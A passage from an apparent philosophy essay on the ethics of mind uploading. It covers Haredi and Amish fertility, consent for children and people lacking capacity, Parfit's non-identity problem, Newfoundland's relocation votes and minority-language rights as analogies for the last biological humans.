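Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jewish, or Haredi, population is growing even faster. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, counted 1.45 million Haredim, nearly twice as many as in 2009, with 6.5 births per woman. Few seem to leave. Lesage and Smerkovich (2025), in *4 facts about religious switching within Judaism in Israel*, found that fewer than 1 per cent of all Jewish Israelis had grown up Haredi and become less observant. The share among people raised Haredi must be several times higher, because they are a minority of Jewish Israelis.

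Such groups will not necessarily grow forever. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, criticise the popular argument that fertile groups must come to dominate the population because they pass their habits on. If nobody joins from outside, a group shrinks whenever its average number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the share of daughters who keep its ways, is below 1. In one of their examples, women in the fertile group have 1.2 daughters on average and 80 per cent of those daughters follow their mothers, so the product is 0.96. A quarter of the daughters born outside the group adopt its ways, but the whole population still declines.

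Groups with high fertility are also having fewer children than they used to. Arenberg and colleagues looked at 48 countries that account for about 60 per cent of the world's births, and found that women's fertility had fallen in all but two. It had also fallen in all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, defined by region, religion, schooling and type of settlement. Haredi women had 7.5 births each two decades ago, and the Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) forecasts a fall to 4.3. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that where lifetime births per woman have fallen to a low level, they have not recovered.

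But even at 4.3 births per woman, more than half of each Haredi generation would have to leave before having children for the group to shrink. Uploading might tempt people away more strongly than cars or the internet, since it offers an escape from death. People who want that escape could wait until old age to upload, though, after they have had children. An Amish grandmother who uploaded on her deathbed would make no difference to the number of Amish, because she was about to die anyway.

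So if biological humans disappeared within a few centuries, free choice alone would not explain it well. Nearly everyone in every community would have had to upload young, or births would have had to collapse, or somebody would have put pressure on the communities that refused. Hanson thinks a dominant culture may well try to repress insular, fertile groups, which he says would raise the risk of extinction. Economic pressure could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, for example if a farming community lost its land to computers and could no longer feed five children per family.

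### Children and people who lack capacity

About a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen and too young to consent to uploading, so universal consent could come only gradually, as children grew up and chose. If nobody uploaded children, a fully consensual mass upload would not finish until about two decades after the last birth.

Medicine has rules for patients who can't consent. Parents decide for young children and must act in the child's best interests. When an adult has lost the capacity to decide, in many legal systems the decision follows what she would have chosen, or her best interests if nobody knows. A proxy has less freedom than a patient who can choose for herself. An adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion and die, but courts regularly overrule parents who refuse one for their child.

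Suppose two healthy parents have decided to upload and want to bring their six-year-old daughter. Parents can make other large decisions, such as emigrating, without a six-year-old's agreement. But a child who emigrates can move back when she is grown, whereas uploading can't be undone and might kill her and put a replica in her place. She could also make this choice herself in fifteen years, though waiting carries a small risk that an accident destroys her brain first. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults shouldn't close off important choices that a child will later be able to make, and uploading her now would close off one of the most important. Her parents can wait, or leave her with relatives if waiting would kill them.

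In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose that the first person to be uploaded be at least 21. They chose the top of the range of ages at which countries set adulthood, 15 to 21, because a more mature person will decide better. They also want a long training period in which volunteers can change their minds, since someone who regretted uploading afterwards might find that the rules forbade switching the emulation off. Much of their caution is meant to protect everyone else, because the first upload might become superintelligent, but the worry about regret applies to any young person.

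A dying child is a different case. If a six-year-old has weeks to live and no treatment is left, her parents could reasonably try uploading even if they thought it would probably fail, as parents now agree to experimental surgery. But they would need to ask whether she could grow up. Her brain is still developing, and an emulation that reproduced its activity but not its growth might leave her with a six-year-old's mind for centuries.

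The rule that healthy children should wait to upload works worst for the last of them. If only a few dozen children remain, a girl among them may grow up with nobody her own age, and joining the uploaded children might be in her best interests. Her parents could then upload her in good conscience, but other adults would have made that the better option by uploading.

A man might write at sixty that he wants to upload if he develops dementia. Once he has the disease, every month of delay means losing memories that a scan could have saved. His written wish gives his family good grounds to act early. If they act late, a faithful emulation will have dementia too, and somebody will have to repair it before he benefits.

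Some people have never had the capacity to form a view about uploading, so nobody can say what they would have chosen. In 1986 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to let a mother have her intellectually disabled adult daughter sterilised for non-medical reasons, because the operation was irreversible and a grave intrusion, and its benefits to the daughter were uncertain. Uploading a healthy person in her position would be at least as grave. A society that refused to upload such people would still have biological members until the last of them died, perhaps eighty years after the last birth. It would need to keep doctors and carers for them, even if uploading them would be cheaper.

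### People who are never born, or who are born digital

Nobody can consent on behalf of people who don't exist yet. Even if never existing wrongs no one, some people who do come to exist might have complaints about the conditions the uploaders left them. Derek Parfit's non-identity problem makes those complaints hard to state.

If Parfit's Clare waited two months to conceive, she would have a different child, because which person you are depends on the egg and sperm you came from. A large social change affects who meets whom and when they conceive, so within a few generations nearly everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed. In another of Parfit's examples, a community decides to use up its resources rather than conserve them. People live slightly better for two centuries, and then much worse for many centuries. But if the community had conserved its resources, the people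 living in those worse centuries would never have been born, so if their lives are worth living, the decision was not worse for them.

Suppose Ruth is born in 2250 in one of the last biological towns, which has 3,000 people and one doctor. She blames the millions who uploaded a century earlier. If they had stayed, her grandparents would probably never have met, so she can't say their leaving made her worse off. But she can still complain to the uploads of 2250, because they could send more doctors and her existence doesn't depend on whether they do.

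Suppose two uploads create a digital child by combining their features, and she complains that she never had a human body. She could not have been biological, because any child her parents had conceived in the ordinary way would have been someone else. This is the non-identity problem, and it probably applies even if they based her on the genome of one of their frozen embryos, since identical twins share a genome but are different people. But a child whose parents uploaded her at age two already existed and could have stayed biological, so the non-identity problem doesn't undermine her complaint.

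The non-identity problem also doesn't excuse everything done to people who would not otherwise exist. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child only because a rich man has paid them for a slave. The child's life might be worth living, and he would not exist without the contract, but few people think the couple did nothing wrong. One explanation is that creating a person can itself violate his rights. A new digital mind quite plausibly has a right not to be someone's property, though it is hard to believe in a right to be made of flesh.

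### Can one refusal bind everyone else?

No one should have a veto over another person's choice to upload or to stay. A holdout who could forbid others to upload could stop a dying stranger from surviving, or demand almost anything in exchange for her permission. If the others could forbid her to stay, they would be destroying her brain against her will. Decisions that people have to make together are harder, such as whether to close the last hospital that treats biological bodies.

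Newfoundland and Labrador has rules for a smaller version of this problem. Under its *Community Relocation Policy* (2021), the province pays remote communities to move if at least 75 per cent of permanent residents of voting age vote to go and the move would save the province about $10 million over 20 years. Households that own their homes get between $250,000 and $270,000. No one has to leave, but the province provides no services to anyone who stays.

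The threshold used to be 90 per cent. In one vote on Little Bay Islands, 85 of 95 voters chose to move, according to Roads & Kingdoms' *Neighbor vs Neighbor on Little Bay Islands*. That was 89.47 per cent, and the province refused to round up. The other ten voters had blocked the money for the 85, who could still move at their own expense. The islanders later voted to go, and the province withdrew its services at the end of 2019, but one couple stayed. The province lowered the threshold in 2021, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Government Updates Community Relocation Policy* (2021).

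Uploading should work the same way in that anyone could go without the holdouts' permission. But the rule on services doesn't suit uploading. A Newfoundlander outvoted by her neighbours can take the money and move to another town with electricity and a doctor, whereas a holdout who loses the last hospital has nowhere else to move, and her only alternative is a procedure that may kill her. That is a strong reason to keep the hospital open for as long as one person needs it. The cost would also be small. In the upload economy imagined earlier, with an output of $1,000 trillion a year, spending $100,000 each on ten thousand biological people would take a millionth of that output.

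Under the relocation policy, people who have lived elsewhere for most of the past year generally lose their vote. By the same logic, uploads should have no vote on closing services that only biological people use. Residents who stay can still accept the relocation money, but only for a year. There would be no good reason to put a time limit on an offer to upload, and a deadline would push people into a decision they might not otherwise make.

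### Do the last biological humans have a claim to a community?

Someone who refuses to upload could stay alive with a hospital and an income, but she might also want someone to marry and a school where her children would have classmates. She can't have these unless other people stay biological too. Speakers of a dying language are in a similar position, because a language is of little use to one person.

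The philosopher Ethan Nowak argues that when a language disappears, its speakers lose the power to do things with words that they could do only in that language, and with it their standing as full members of a linguistic community. Even so, *On the Right to Linguistic Survival* concludes that a right to a language's survival would be extremely hard to justify, whether it belonged to individual speakers or to the whole group.

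In *The Justification of Minority Language Rights*, Patten imagines Frisian declining in the Netherlands, where nearly all its speakers also speak Dutch. Some speakers want others to keep using it, but those others may prefer not to. Patten compares the first group to Alice, who loves independent films but lives in a small town whose only cinema shows blockbusters. She may be unlucky, but her neighbours have no duty to buy tickets to the films she likes. In the same way, a holdout who simply wants there always to be biological humans has no claim on anyone else to remain one.

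Patten thinks the case is stronger when people can't switch languages. Speakers of only one language may find it too hard to learn another, and if their community collapses, they lose the range of options a person needs to run her own life. They therefore have a claim to help while the community is still viable. Holdouts are more like these speakers than like the Frisians, because they can switch only by uploading.

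The resemblance isn't complete, since uploads and biological humans can talk to each other. A holdout could take a degree from an uploaded professor or play chess with an uploaded friend. She would lack a smaller set of things: a partner who will grow old with her, playmates for her children, and company at her own speed. Patten's discussion of interpreters is useful for the last of these. A defendant who doesn't know the language of the court has a right to an interpreter, because otherwise he can't have a fair trial. If uploads think a thousand times faster than a holdout, she could similarly claim that any hearing about her property should run at her pace.

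Nobody could be forced to provide the partner or the playmates, but governments could help scattered holdouts who wanted to live near each other settle in one region. Patten also argues that speakers can object when public institutions bias the process against their language, even if they have no right to a particular result. The same objection would apply to a government that subsidised uploading while closing schools for biological children.

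The timing of help matters because Patten's argument about options supports protecting communities that are close to collapse, but gives little reason to protect those that have already collapsed. In those cases, it may be kinder to help people join the majority. If uploads waited until only twelve elderly holdouts were left, there would be no viable community to protect. The uploads could still offer care and friendship, but the twelve could fairly object that they had needed help a generation earlier.

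A right to a viable community does not include a right to unlimited growth at other people's expense. A community of ten thousand that doubled every 20 years would reach 800 million people in a little over three centuries, and supporting them at $100,000 each would then take 8 per cent of output.

### Could uploads bring biological humans back?

Peter Gerdes, a reader commenting on the exchange between Caplan and Hanson at Econlib, asked whether people could go extinct at all once ems exist. To him, scanning a brain seemed much harder than assembling a human genome and making synthetic sperm and eggs. He thought the cells would only need to be good enough for the DNA to steer their descendants in the right direction.

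He may be right about the genome, but there are other difficulties. In 2025 an American woman gave birth to a healthy boy from an embryo that had been frozen for more than thirty years. Uploads could keep embryos too, but they would have no women to carry them, and nobody has yet grown a human baby to term in an artificial womb. Attempts to revive extinct animals can also fail. The last bucardo, a wild goat from the Pyrenees, died in 2000. Researchers had frozen some of her cells, and in 2003 a goat gave birth to her clone, which died within minutes of a lung defect.

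People sometimes say that the bucardo is the only animal to have gone extinct twice. If so, a species can stop being extinct, and biological humans would be extinct from the day the last one uploaded, even if the uploads had stored the means to bring them back. Torres's terminal extinction, by contrast, has to be permanent, so if a human were born later, terminal extinction would not have happened. Death raises the same question. When doctors restart a heart after ten minutes, some people say the patient died and came back, and others say he was never dead, but both describe the same events correctly.

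How much comfort we should take from the possibility of revival depends on whether anybody would carry it out. A closed restaurant whose owners have kept the premises and the recipes is in a better state than a demolished one, but it is still closed and may never reopen. Uploads might lose interest. To an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain, a century would feel like 100,000 years, about twenty times as long as people have been writing. Few promises would last that long unless the uploads started growing children early or kept some copies of themselves running slowly to carry out the revival.

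Reliable embryo storage would still ease the burden on the last holdouts. If each departure from a group of ten thousand brought the species closer to a permanent end, a woman who wanted to join her uploaded husband would face a painful decision. With stored embryos and working artificial wombs, she could leave knowing that the species could still be revived.

Uploads would have to consider the children as well as the species. The first of them would grow up without biological parents, in a world built for minds unlike theirs, and a handful would be desperately lonely. Because of the non-identity problem, they could hardly complain of having been created, provided their lives were worth living. But they would have every claim that Ruth has on the uploads around her, and the uploads could not say that someone else had put them in that position. As adults they would also have to be free to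 upload, and if they all did so before having children, the species would be gone again within a generation.
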